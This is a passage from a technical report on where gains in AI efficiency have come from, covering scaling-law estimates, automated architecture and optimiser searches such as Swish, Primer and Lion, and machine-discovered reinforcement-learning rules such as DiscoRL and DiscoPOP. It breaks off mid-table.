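The Kaplan model is large but was trained on too little text. A Chinchilla model can reach the same loss of 2.23 with 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a 3.4-fold gain in compute efficiency. (Using the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter instead of the table's 62 gives almost the same loss.) At 10²³ FLOPs the gain is about 7-fold, because the Kaplan rule adds too little text as compute grows. Ho and colleagues estimated smaller gains, from 1.75-fold for models like GPT-2 to 4-fold for much larger ones.

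Part of this gain came from correcting Kaplan's error, which later work traced partly to the small size of the models in the experiments.

### Where the 88% comes from

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOPs on the trend they use, and arrived at a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
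| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The 88% is the combined share of the first two rows. The third row is what remains after dividing the total of 3,360 by 352 and 3.7, and it is close to the product of 1.33 for the refinements and 2 for mixture-of-experts layers. Another set of figures in the same paper has a total of 6,930 and a share of 89%, so the share is evidently more stable than the total.

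The weakest part of the calculation is its extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the calculation extends the curves to more than 50,000 times the compute in the data. If the gap between the exponents of the LSTM and the transformer were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total would be 485 with the smaller gap or 35,860 with the larger. The two large changes would still account for most of the total in both cases. The result also depends on the compute budget. Ho and colleagues put the largest models of the time at around 10²⁵ FLOPs, where the fitted curves would make the retro transformer about 12,000 times as efficient as the LSTM, up from about 1,300 at 10²².

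The comparison may also underrate the LSTM, which had one layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but LSTMs a thousand times larger might need a different design. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Just switching off dropout lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and other changes might help too. On the other hand, all the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which hides the transformer's advantage on long texts. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

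The refinements may also account for more of the progress. The modern transformer's exponent is only slightly higher than the retro transformer's, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the two as equal. If this small difference is extrapolated in the same way as the large one, the refinements' contribution grows by another factor of 1.9 between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOPs, and the share of the two large changes falls to about 82%.

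The most serious omission is better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test because losses on different texts are not comparable. They cite a claimed tenfold gain for one carefully filtered collection, although most common collections in the same study were within a factor of three of one another. Adding a tenfold data gain to the table would reduce the share of the two large changes from 88% to 69%.

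Data quality may deserve even more weight than that. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares two upgrades. One replaces the GPT-2 recipe with that of OLMo-2, a later open model. The other replaces OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, with UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select useful text. Taken at face value, the comparison implies that data engineering produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, though the podcast's writers call that interpretation naive. Because the period begins after the transformer's arrival, even the naive interpretation would reduce the importance only of later changes to the model, not of the transformer itself. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise lists data quality and a handful of scale-dependent changes as possible sources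 of most of the measured gain.

### How other estimates compare

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a problem for any estimate based on published models. Laboratories decide how much text to train on after they see how well their methods work. If laboratories with better methods also use more text, the estimate attributes the methods' effect to the text and is too low. If they use less text because they are already ahead, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in a case of the second.

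The error might be very large. Ho and colleagues estimated the exponent for training text at 0.04, but controlled experiments give about 0.37. The rate of progress is a yearly effect divided by this exponent, so the rate could be about nine times too high. Because the rate compounds, correcting a ninefold error would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. That is hard to reconcile with the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly in small models. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, and the exponents could differ for other reasons, such as the range of model sizes.

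Later statistical work hasn't removed the problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put results from many tests on one scale and found efficiency gains higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. This agreement is only partly reassuring because their data are also observational. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a related problem with three published rates that look almost identical, with halving times between six and eight months. Two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one, so they don't confirm each other.

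Estimates for single ideas vary even more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* puts the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold, although the upper figure compares one transformer with an ensemble of older models. Compared with the best earlier single model on English-to-German translation, the gain was at least sixfold.

For mixture-of-experts layers, the same paper gives a 7- to 11-fold gain, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2-fold or less. The 11 comes from dividing the training time of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, by that of DeepSeek-V3, but those models differ in many other ways. The 7 is the training speed-up of the Switch Transformer over an ordinary model that uses the same computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues base their estimate on several studies, including one of vision models that found slightly less than 2. Their estimate assumes a constant number of experts,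 and there are signs that adding experts as models grow brings larger gains. A factor of 2 would make mixture of experts responsible for about 9% of the 3,360-fold total, and a factor of 7 would raise its share to about a fifth.

### Ideas or computation

Gundlach and colleagues point out that their result has two interpretations. One is that a couple of ideas carried most of the progress. The other is that growing budgets did, because the ideas were worth little until people spent more on them. The fitted curves make it possible to compare the two, as long as one remembers that the right-hand column is an extrapolation:

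| Loss | 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.26 | 3.23 |
| Retro transformer | 4.72 | 2.73 |

The loss falls by 2.53 from the top left to the bottom right. A million times more computation accounts for about 2.0 of this, and the change of design for only about 0.5, whichever change is made first. By this measure, about four fifths of the reduction came from computation. Using a different method, Ho and colleagues similarly attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling.

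The transformer lowers the loss by about the same amount at 10¹⁶ FLOPs as at 10²², but matching it with an LSTM takes far more extra computation at the larger budget. An LSTM needs 14 times as much computation as the transformer at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and about 1,300 times as much at 10²², because its loss falls so slowly at that scale. The transformer's importance therefore depends on whether it is measured by how much it improved the models or by how much computation it saved.

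The choice of reference also changes the measured rate of progress. If developers kept training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more and more compute and invented nothing, their measured efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at 2 relative to an ordinary transformer. A steady rise in measured efficiency is therefore poor evidence that people or AI systems are still finding new ideas.

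### Clark's argument about Lego

Clark asks whether AI research resembles discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and mostly favours Lego. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it larger, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. Occasionally someone has an idea that makes everything more efficient, and Clark's examples are the transformer and mixture-of-experts models. Since AI can already do much of the routine scaling and repair, he thinks even uncreative systems could probably advance the field, though more slowly than systems with new insights.

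The evidence on computation supports his view. Scaling lowered the loss more than any design change did, and it takes a great deal of engineering. The move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also fits his description, and it shows that a scale-dependent gain doesn't have to come from a radical idea. Chinchilla's rule came from training many models with different balances of size and text and fitting curves to the results, which is methodical work that a research agent could plausibly do.

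The transformer is the problem for his argument. A laboratory limited to LSTMs would have needed 352 times as much computation in 2023 to match even a badly balanced transformer. Computing budgets were growing 4.2-fold a year, so this is about four years of growth, and the gap would have kept widening. "More slowly" could therefore mean much more slowly. An LSTM also has to compute its steps in order, which would have made it hard to use that much computation.

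However, none of these calculations measures labour. Most researchers may well spend most of their time on the ordinary loop, as Clark says, while a few of them produce most of the gain in efficiency. In that case, automating the loop would replace much of the work but not the part that mattered most in 2017. We also can't tell from past gains whether the next few years of progress need another idea of that size. The calculations also cover only pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the later shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, and reinforcement learning contributed much to that shift.

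### What small experiments miss

Human researchers and automated systems both test most ideas on small models, because large ones cost too much. This works for changes like SwiGLU, whose gain is about the same at every scale, but it works badly for changes whose gain depends on scale. The transformer would have passed a small test, since it already beat the LSTM at the lowest budgets measured, but the test would have understated its gain, showing a useful improvement of less than tenfold.

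An idea that starts out worse would fail a small-scale test. Suppose a new design has the retro transformer's exponent but is only half as efficient as an LSTM at a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Anyone who compared the two at that budget would discard the new design. By the fitted exponents, it would match the LSTM at less than 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and be 15 times as efficient at 10²² FLOPs.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports a mild case of this. Its experiments compared models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters after the same number of training steps. Sparse attention, in which each word attends to only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model, meaning it roughly doubled the computation needed. In the larger model its gain was 0.96. The gain from multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values, rose from 0.67 to 0.93. Neither became an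 improvement, so the results show only a promising trend. By contrast, the combined gain from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster implementation of attention fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one, even though the paper classifies all three as independent of scale.

A better test would train each candidate at several sizes and compare the slopes. This need not take much compute, since the final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight older GPUs. But slopes from small models are still unreliable for predicting how large ones will behave, as the range from 485 to 35,860 shows. A program that keeps whatever scores best in one short training run will tend to collect refinements, and it could discard a better idea with no sign that it had found one.

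## Architectures and optimisers found by automated search, 2016 to 2023

An automated search is a program that generates candidate designs, tests them and uses the scores to generate better ones. Google researchers ran most of the best-known searches of this period and scored nearly every candidate with a short training run on a small model. Enough time has passed that it is fairly clear which results came into wide use.

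### How the first search worked

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network to design others. A small LSTM, called the controller, described an image classifier one choice at a time. For each layer it picked the height, width and number of the filters, which are small grids of weights that a convolution slides across the picture. The loop had four steps:

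1. The controller samples a description.
2. A program builds that network and trains it on 45,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes.
3. The trained network classifies 5,000 other pictures, and its accuracy determines the reward.
4. A policy gradient update makes the choices in high-scoring descriptions more probable, and the controller samples again.

With four options for each of the three choices, a layer has 64 possible forms and a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷, before counting the connections between layers. The controller tried 12,800 networks, training 800 at a time on 800 GPUs.

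Zoph and Le's best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar human-designed network and 3.46% for the best human-designed one. But the search itself produced a network with an error rate of 4.47%, which Zoph and Le reduced to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. They had also decided where to put two of the pooling layers, which shrink the image.

In "Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning" (2016), Zoph and Le also searched for a replacement for the LSTM cell and tested the result on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. The new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A value of 62.4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 62 equally likely words.) The cell also raised the score of Google's translation system by 0.5 BLEU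 without retuning. The transformer, introduced in 2017, made the choice of recurrent cell much less important.

### Random search as a rival

Random search picks designs blindly from the same search space, tests them and keeps the best. Zoph and Le reported that their controller beat it. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, doubted that later methods had faced a fair comparison. One leading method, ENAS, had competed against a single random design, and another, DARTS, against eight. With about the same computation as DARTS, Li and Talwalkar tested more than 300 by stopping the weak ones early. They also tried a version in which all candidates share one set of weights, so that nobody has to train each from scratch. Lower perplexity is better:

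| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 |
| ENAS, retrained with other code | 58.6 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights, two runs | 55.5 and 56.5 |
| Ordinary LSTM with automatically tuned settings | 56.3 |
| LSTM with an output layer improved by people | 54.4 |

The last two rows count against automated search at least as strongly as the random searches do, because neither model needed a new cell. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers from the main conferences and could not reproduce any of them exactly from the published material.

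Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared search methods with the average of eight random designs, a lower bar than the best of many. They tested eight methods on five image datasets, and search did worse than this average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from search was 0.69 percentage points, while a better training recipe added more than 3. They also trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS uses, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%, because people had defined the space so that nearly every design in it was good.

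*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) concludes that architecture search "by and large does not work". That is too sweeping. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, pointed out that most of the negative results came from small datasets, and they compared the methods on ImageNet, a much larger set of pictures, in three increasingly large spaces. Twenty random designs cost about as much as one run of their search. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

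| Possible designs | Search | Best of 20 random designs | Best of 250 | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 76.3 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| 10²⁸ | 76.4 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.2 |
| 10⁴³ | 76.6 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 76.5 |

The search's advantage over random designs grows with the size of the search space, which suggests that the search contributed to the results. But it beat earlier models, some of which were also found by search, by at most 0.2 points. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) state in *Neural Architecture Search* that search has outpaced the best human designs on many tasks. That can be true even if no search has found a new principle, because a better combination of known parts is enough to win on a benchmark.

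### Swish and its place in SwiGLU

Without a non-linear function between them, the layers of a network would amount to a single linear layer. In 2017 the usual function was ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, used automated search to find a better one. They supplied 25 functions of one input, such as sin(x) and the sigmoid σ(x), and ten ways of combining two inputs. The shortest formulas apply two of these functions and combine the results, which gives at most 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 candidates, few enough to try them all. For longer formulas, they trained a controller with PPO.

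The winner, which they named Swish, was

$$f(x) = x\,\sigma(\beta x)$$

where β is either fixed or learned. Ramachandran and colleagues found the formula on a small image network and then tested it on nine kinds of larger model, where it beat ReLU every time. On ImageNet it added 0.9 points in one network and 0.6 in another.

However, one of the ten combinations they had supplied was σ(x₁)·x₂, and putting βx and x into it gives Swish, so the program had very little to add. Researchers had also already proposed the case β = 1. *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017), by a group that included Stefan Elfwing, appeared eight months before the Swish paper and describes this case as the group's own recent proposal. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge the match. The current version of *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) also reports trying x·σ(x), so the idea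 may be older still.

Swish reached language models through a person. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, combined it with the gated linear unit (GLU), which Dauphin and others had introduced in 2017:

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW_1)\otimes xW_2\big)W_3$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes multiplication of matching entries, so each entry of xW₁ determines how much the matching entry of xW₂ is scaled. If an entry of xW₂ is 3 and the matching entry of xW₁ is 2, the result is 1.76 × 3 = 5.3. If the entry of xW₁ is −2 instead, the result is −0.24 × 3 = −0.7.

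Narang and colleagues tested these parts separately. The losses below come from transformers with learned position vectors, so they differ slightly from the ones given for SwiGLU earlier:

| Non-linear function | Final loss |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.865 |
| Swish | 1.865 |
| GLU, with a plain sigmoid as the gate | 1.834 |
| GeGLU, with the human-designed GELU in the gate | 1.807 |
| SwiGLU | 1.806 |

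Swish brought no improvement by itself. Most of the improvement came from the gate, and a function designed by people worked just as well as Swish inside it. Current models also leave out the adjustable β. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) defines SwiGLU with β = 1 and lists Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, among the models that use it. These models therefore use exactly the function that Elfwing's group had proposed. The search brought that function publicity and much broader testing, but language models would probably be about as good today if nobody had run the search.

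Shazeer offered no theory of why SwiGLU works and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the reasons poorly understood. Developers adopted SwiGLU anyway, as they had kept using Adam despite the error in its convergence proof.

### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

After 2017, researchers could start a search from the transformer. So, Liang and Le were the first to do this for language, according to *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022), and published the Evolved Transformer in 2019. They replaced the controller with evolution, in which a program keeps a population of designs, copies a good one, changes the copy at random and tests it.

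The search produced the Evolved Transformer, which added convolutions and split some layers into parallel branches. It matched the big transformer on translation with about 38% fewer parameters, according to So and colleagues. The search cost up to 150,000 dollars and ran on 200 of Google's TPU chips, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). In the retest by Narang and colleagues, the Evolved Transformer had a worse loss than the plain one, 1.890 against 1.865. It needed 13% fewer operations but completed 20% fewer training steps per second. The search had optimised the design for translation, while the retest measured loss on web text, so the retest doesn't refute the original claim. It suggests that the design was too specialised to replace the plain transformer in general use.

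So and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, used evolutionary search at a lower level, where it could delete, insert, alter or swap single instructions in the program that defines the model. Two changes accounted for most of the benefit. One squares the output of ReLU, and the other adds a small convolution over neighbouring words after the network computes the queries, keys and values. *Primer* claims a fourfold saving in training computation at 500 million parameters and a threefold saving in a comparison at 1.9 billion.

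If those savings held up in general, Primer would be the largest gain from any search described here, but similar claims for hand-designed changes have usually shrunk when other groups tested them. NVIDIA used one part of Primer, squared ReLU, in its Nemotron-4 models. Primer keeps attention and the transformer's overall layout, so it is a refinement, though perhaps a very good one.

### AutoML-Zero and the value of rediscovery

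In *AutoML-Zero*, Real and colleagues (2020) started an evolutionary search from empty programs, which it could fill only with basic mathematical operations. On simple problems, the search assembled a neural network that learned by gradient descent. In experiments that started from an existing algorithm, the search added something like dropout when training data was scarce and a shrinking step size when training had to be fast.

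Building gradient descent from arithmetic operations is more inventive than choosing a filter size. Finding it by random mutation is also clearer evidence of invention than a similar result from a language model would be, because a language model could have reproduced it from its training text.

Even so, AutoML-Zero's rediscovery of known methods is weaker evidence than a new discovery would be. The researchers knew that good answers existed and roughly what they looked like, so they could choose operations and tasks that made those answers reachable. They also knew when to stop adjusting the experiment. Someone looking for an unknown method has neither advantage, and might not recognise it in convoluted code. The rediscovery also didn't improve anyone's models, because the field already had gradient descent. AutoML-Zero shows that evolutionary search can succeed in a large space of programs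 on toy problems, but not that it can find anything better than the known methods.

### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used this approach to search for an optimiser that people would use in practice. Each candidate was a short program that took the parameters, gradient and step size and returned an update. It could use 45 mathematical functions and store two running quantities, as Adam does. The population began as copies of AdamW, and each mutation inserted, deleted or altered one line.

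The best of more than two million randomly generated programs was still much worse than AdamW. Evolutionary search did better, helped by a filter that caught faulty programs and recognised duplicates before running them. One search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only a tenth of them had to be tested by training a model. Each test took at most 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole project used about 3,000 chip-days.

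The models on which people would use the result could be more than 10,000 times larger than the test models. Chen and colleagues saw many programs keep improving on the small tests while getting worse on larger ones. They therefore put the promising candidates through a series of bigger tests, and then simplified the winner. By the end of a search, about 70% of the lines in a typical program had no effect, and software could delete those automatically. Here are the main lines that remained, with g for the gradient and v for the stored memory:

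| In the discovered program | Effect | In the published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clip g, then take its arcsine | Limits and slightly distorts the gradient | Gone |
| m = 0.101g + 0.899v | Mixes the gradient with the memory | Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 |
| m ÷ √(m²) | Gives +1 or −1 | Written as sign(m) |
| v = −0.109g + 1.109m | Updates the memory | Weights of 0.01 and 0.99 |
| m = cosh(update) | None, because the next step overwrites m | Gone |

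The fourth line looks strange, but substituting the second line into it gives v = 0.003g + 0.997v, an ordinary moving average. The default of 0.99 in the published rule shortens the memory from roughly 330 steps to 100. Removing the useless last line is also what lets Lion use less memory than Adam. With the defaults filled in, and λ for the strength of weight decay, the rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\big(\text{sign}(0.9\,v + 0.1\,g) + \lambda\,\theta\big), \qquad v \leftarrow 0.99\,v + 0.01\,g$$

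The newest gradient has ten times as much weight in choosing the direction as it does in the memory. For example, if the memory v is 0.05 and the newest gradient g is −1, the weighted sum is 0.045 − 0.1 = −0.055, so the parameter follows the new gradient. The memory only falls to 0.0395, so if the next gradient is close to zero, the parameter reverses direction.

Optimisers that used only the sign of an averaged gradient already existed, including one by Bernstein and others from 2018. The new element was using one weighting to compute the step and another to update the stored average. The idea is small, but unlike Swish, it seems to have originated with the search.

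Chen and colleagues claimed that Lion cut training computation by a factor of up to 5 in one image experiment, 2.3 for an image generator and 2 for language models. They also reported that its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets. In later tests, Wen and colleagues found no general speed-up for language models, which supports this caveat.

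Google adopted Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the abrupt sign function can cause convergence problems in some models and describes a smoother variant, RLion. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates and presents this as independent support. That support is weaker than it sounds because the search used training runs of only 500 steps and people designed it two years after Lion appeared.

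### Who drew the search space

In all these cases people chose the problem, the score and the building blocks. They sometimes had to change the search space before a discovery was possible. As the AutoML-Zero paper says, in a line quoted in Big Think's *New AI improves itself through Darwinian-style evolution*, "you cannot discover what you cannot search for." Earlier searches for optimisers, for example, treated momentum as a fixed ingredient, so they could not have produced Lion, which depends on a change in how momentum works. Chen's team made that change possible by letting programs rewrite the momentum step.

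The transformer lay outside both of Zoph and Le's search spaces, one of which contained convolutional networks and the other recurrent cells. The controller could rearrange the inside of a cell, but it could not design a network that connected word 50 directly to word 1. The controller itself used a form of attention, the key component of the transformer, to decide which earlier layers a new layer should connect to, but Zoph and Le did not include attention among the building blocks it could choose from.

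Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, report that early searches for language models mainly explored recurrent cells and the connections between them. They say this narrowness is arguably why no search found self-attention before people did. None of the prominent search spaces could express self-attention, but more flexible evolutionary methods existed before 2017, so it is hard to rule out that some little-known space could have.

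A wider search space would not necessarily have produced the transformer. Suppose that self-attention requires six correct choices with ten options each. A random design then has a one in a million chance of containing it, and a design with five of the six may score no better than one with none. In that case, evolutionary search has no partial improvements to select. The narrow spaces were easy to search because people had already removed most of the bad designs, but in doing so they had also removed most of the surprising ones.

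Woehrle and colleagues have built a space in which a program can assemble attention from matrix products, softmaxes and similar operations. In language tasks, a random design can easily use the word it is supposed to predict, so their software tracks which numbers contain information from later words and blocks those numbers. Searches that started from scratch found capable models, but only at small scale, with about 300,000 parameters on artificial tasks and at most 20 million on text. The designers knew in advance that the space had to contain the transformer, so finding attention there would be another rediscovery.

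Human researchers also work within limits. Uszkoreit's group probably would not have invented the transformer without the attention mechanism it inherited from Bahdanau and colleagues. But the group could decide partway through its research that recurrence was optional, whereas Zoph and Le's controller could not remove recurrence from a search space made of recurrent cells. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* that a language model that edits code has no such formal boundary. Its training data may still limit what it tries, however.

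## Reinforcement-learning rules discovered by machines

PPO and GRPO are learning rules that people wrote by hand. A program can also search for such a rule by training agents with candidate rules and changing the rule so that the agents learn better. Two well-known results are DiscoRL, a neural network from Google DeepMind that acts as a learning rule and was trained on games, and DiscoPOP, a formula that GPT-4 proposed for training language models on human preferences.

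### Learning a learning rule

Learning a rule takes two loops. In the inner loop, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and the rule turns its experience into changes of its parameters θ. The outer loop measures how well the agent then performs and adjusts the rule's own weights w. The search that found Lion did this by random mutation. If the rule is differentiable, the outer loop can use a gradient instead:

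$$\theta' = \theta + U_w(\theta), \qquad \frac{dJ}{dw} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta'}\cdot\frac{d\theta'}{dw}$$

Here U is the update that the rule makes and J is the agent's performance afterwards. Suppose an agent has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and its performance is J = −(θ − 3)², which is highest when θ is 3. The agent's experience gives a step of 2, and the rule multiplies this step by w. If w is 1, θ moves to 2. The first factor of the gradient is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 and the second is also 2, so the gradient is 4 and w should rise. An outer step size of 0.1 raises w to 1.4. With the new rule, a fresh agent would move θ to 2.8, and its performance would be −0.04 instead of −1.

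DiscoRL does this with a whole network of weights and many updates in a row. A game score isn't a smooth function of the agent's parameters, so DiscoRL has to estimate the first factor from further play, much as policy gradients are estimated.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), an earlier paper led by Junhyuk Oh, described a program that learned both what an agent should predict and how the agent should learn from those predictions. The program learned this rule on simple tasks such as grid worlds, but the rule also worked to some extent on Atari games.

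### What DiscoRL reads and returns

Most hand-written rules have the agent predict its future reward, usually with a discount for delay. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 10 that is 100 steps away adds 3.7 to the prediction. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave their agents extra predictions with no assigned meaning and left the outer loop to find a use for them. One update works like this:

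1. The agent plays, and at each moment it outputs action probabilities and its predictions.
2. The rule's network reads the actions, the rewards and the agent's outputs. It returns targets, which are the probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced.
3. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards the targets.
4. The outer loop estimates how well the updated agent performs, traces the effect back through steps 3 and 2, and adjusts the rule's network.

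Hundreds of agents did this in parallel, each in its own environment but all with the same rule. The rule started with random weights, so the first agents learned nothing useful. Gaspard (2026), who later reran the procedure on a small scale, reports in *GREMLIN* that each agent lasted between 20 and 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. The rule also has a memory that persists between updates, so it can update an agent differently late in training than early on.

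Some of the extra predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards, and others the entropy of the agent's future policy, though nobody had designed the program to predict either. Entropy measures how undecided the agent is. An agent that gives two actions equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, and one that is 99% sure of its choice has an entropy of 0.06. A standard value function adds all future rewards into one number, so it can't distinguish one large reward from many small ones, and it doesn't measure indecision.

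However, people had already chosen the environments, the goal of maximising reward, the information the rule could read, and the idea that it should work by issuing targets. The equations in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) show that the agents also kept a conventional value estimate with a hand-written loss, so DiscoRL supplemented the value function rather than replacing it.

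### Results on familiar and unfamiliar games

Oh and colleagues trained a first version, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. It scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules, according to the summary *Paper Notes* (2026). The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play normally scores 0 and a human player 1. The result is less impressive than it looks because the outer loop had optimised the rule on the same 57 games, although researchers have also spent a decade adjusting their own rules to Atari.

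More importantly, Disco57 performed well, without any changes, on two benchmarks that weren't used to discover it: ProcGen, which has randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. Oh and colleagues then added both to the training set to produce a stronger rule, Disco103. They tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which weren't used to train either rule. They describe the results across all the benchmarks as better than the state of the art or competitive with it, so DiscoRL didn't beat the state of the art on every benchmark. They also found that the rule worked for agents with more parameters than those used to discover it, and that more varied training environments produced better rules.

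The search for Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPUv3 cores, or about 5,100 core-days. The search for Lion was roughly the same scale, although it used different chips. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total.

### Independent tests

Goldie, Wang and colleagues wrote in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) that comparisons between ways of learning such rules were severely lacking. Google's release of Disco103 and its code has since let outsiders run some tests.

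Gaspard compared it with DQN, a human-designed method from 2015 that learns the value of each action. Each figure is the average score of five agents after 4 million steps, and higher is better:

| Task | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
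| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 scored lower than DQN on four of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest is well within the noise. On Breakout it barely beat an untrained rule, although Breakout was one of its training games. The agents were tiny networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they had far less time to learn than DiscoRL's agents did, so the table is weak evidence of how Disco103 performs at the scale it was made for. The results do show that Disco103 is not a safe default for small problems, which PPO and DQN more or less are.

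Gaspard also repeated the discovery procedure from random weights, using 16 artificial games and 225 million steps, less than a hundredth of what Disco57 needed. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested, six of them designed by people, but lost to DQN on most. Although this was a single run, it is decent evidence that the outer loop works outside Google. It doesn't reproduce the main result, which would take much more computation.

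Luo rewrote Disco103 in PyTorch, checked that it closely matched the original, and tested it on small problems. It did better than DQN on an endless version of a ball-catching game (0.94 against 0.77) and worse on a tracking task (0.73 against 0.96). With the rule's memory working, agents learned to catch the ball whether the rewards were a thousand times smaller or a thousand times larger than usual. When Luo reset the memory after every update, they no longer coped with the smaller rewards. The memory evidently helps the rule adjust to the size of the rewards, which people usually have to do by hand.

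Another of Luo's tests shows how comparisons can mislead. When the game's controls were suddenly reversed, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but DQN was slightly ahead once both methods stored the same amount of past experience.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested the rule on teams of agents, a setting further from its training. In a kitchen game, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO. In a short navigation experiment, however, the partner's learning hid a decline in the agent that Disco103 was training. The teams improved, but that agent did slightly worse when paired with its original partner.

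### DiscoPOP

DPO's loss can be written as log(1 + e^(−x)), where x is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the answer a person preferred over the one they rejected. Other researchers had already pointed out that many other functions of x could replace this loss. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to find a better one.

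They showed GPT-4 several known losses as code, together with their scores. GPT-4 wrote a new one, a program checked that it ran, and the team used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 also grades, went back into the prompt for the next attempt. After about 100 attempts, Lu and colleagues picked out this formula and named it DiscoPOP:

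$$f(x) = \big(1-\sigma(x/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-x}) + \sigma(x/\tau)\,e^{-x}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

It is a blend of DPO's loss and an exponential loss, and the blend shifts towards the exponential as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. Both ingredients were old, and the new part is the shifting weight. With β = 0.05, the value used in the search, the two losses compare as follows:

| Odds of the preferred answer since the start | x | DPO | DiscoPOP |
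|---|---|---|---|
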